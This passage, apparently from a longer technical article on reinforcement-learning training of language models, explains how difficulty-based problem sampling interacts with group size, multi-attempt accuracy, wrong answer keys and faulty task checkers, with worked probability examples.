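A fixed labelling budget also favours hard problems. Pikus and colleagues chose their problems once, before training, and didn't replace the easy ones that the model soon always solved. A hard problem can become a medium one as the model improves, so it stays useful for longer. A sampler that chooses again at every step, from a pool that already has answer keys, doesn't need problems that stay useful for long. One can combine the two strategies by paying for answer keys to fairly hard problems and then sampling those whose current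 pass rates are intermediate.

Whether a problem is too hard depends on how many answers are sampled per prompt. At a pass rate of 0.05, going from eight answers to 32 raises the chance of getting both right and wrong answers in a group from 34% to 81%, but takes four times the compute. Studies that use different group sizes can therefore correctly reach different conclusions about whether the same prompt is too hard.

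Finally, the result can depend on how many attempts the model gets in the test. Plyusov and colleagues found that training with groups of eight answers per prompt gave better accuracy on a single attempt than groups of two, but a lower chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. They argue that a mixed group, with both correct and incorrect answers, can leave out a rare correct solution, and training then shifts probability towards the correct solutions it did include. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and 2% of its answers use an unusual correct method. The chance that a group is mixed but lacks that method is 48% with two answers, 84% with eight and 52% with 32. To counter this, they multiply each group's advantages by (1 − share correct)^γ, which gives less weight to prompts the model finds easy. With Qwen2.5-7B and eight answers per prompt, this raised the average chance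 of solving a maths problem within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that a curriculum of problems near the limit of the model's ability improves results more consistently than ordinary training when the model gets many attempts at each problem. Reporting only single-attempt accuracy could hide this benefit of harder prompts.

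### Wrong answer keys

If a problem's answer key is wrong, the checker rejects correct answers and the pass rate is close to zero, so a sampler classes the problem as very hard. Selecting for difficulty therefore raises the share of problems with wrong keys. In a pool of 10,000 problems with 100 wrong keys, nearly all the wrong keys could fall in the hardest 1,000 problems. A training set made up of those 1,000 would then have wrong keys for about 10% of its problems, compared with 1% in the full pool.

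A wrong answer key can do more damage than an unsolvable maze. Suppose the key lists a common mistake as the correct answer, and the model makes that mistake 5% of the time and otherwise answers correctly. A group of eight answers will then be mixed, with some marked right and others wrong, 34% of the time. If only one of the eight is the mistake, it gets an advantage of 2.65, and training makes the seven correct answers less likely. Sampling 16 answers to find a first "success" raises the chance of a mixed group to 56%. DAPO's filter would not catch this problem, because it keeps mixed groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found that some hard problems had answers that didn't match their questions, and that these mismatches made models worse.

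A model's answers can help find errors in the answer key. Wrong answers to a truly hard problem often vary, so if seven of eight attempts agree on an answer that differs from the key, someone should check the key before the sampler selects that problem more often. The key may still be right, because a model can make the same mistake every time, so automatically replacing the key with the most common answer would be risky.

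Tasks with more complicated checkers need a wider audit. *UI-Mate* describes an audit in which a language model reviewed checkers that had already passed an automatic test and found that about 18% didn't match their tasks' instructions. The most common fault, in 40% of those cases, was overly strict matching, which makes a task look harder than it is. Another 23% had checks that tested nothing meaningful, which can make a task look easy. The developers send faulty tasks for repair instead of deleting them, because checkers are most likely to misjudge the difficult, realistic tasks that the developers most want to keep.
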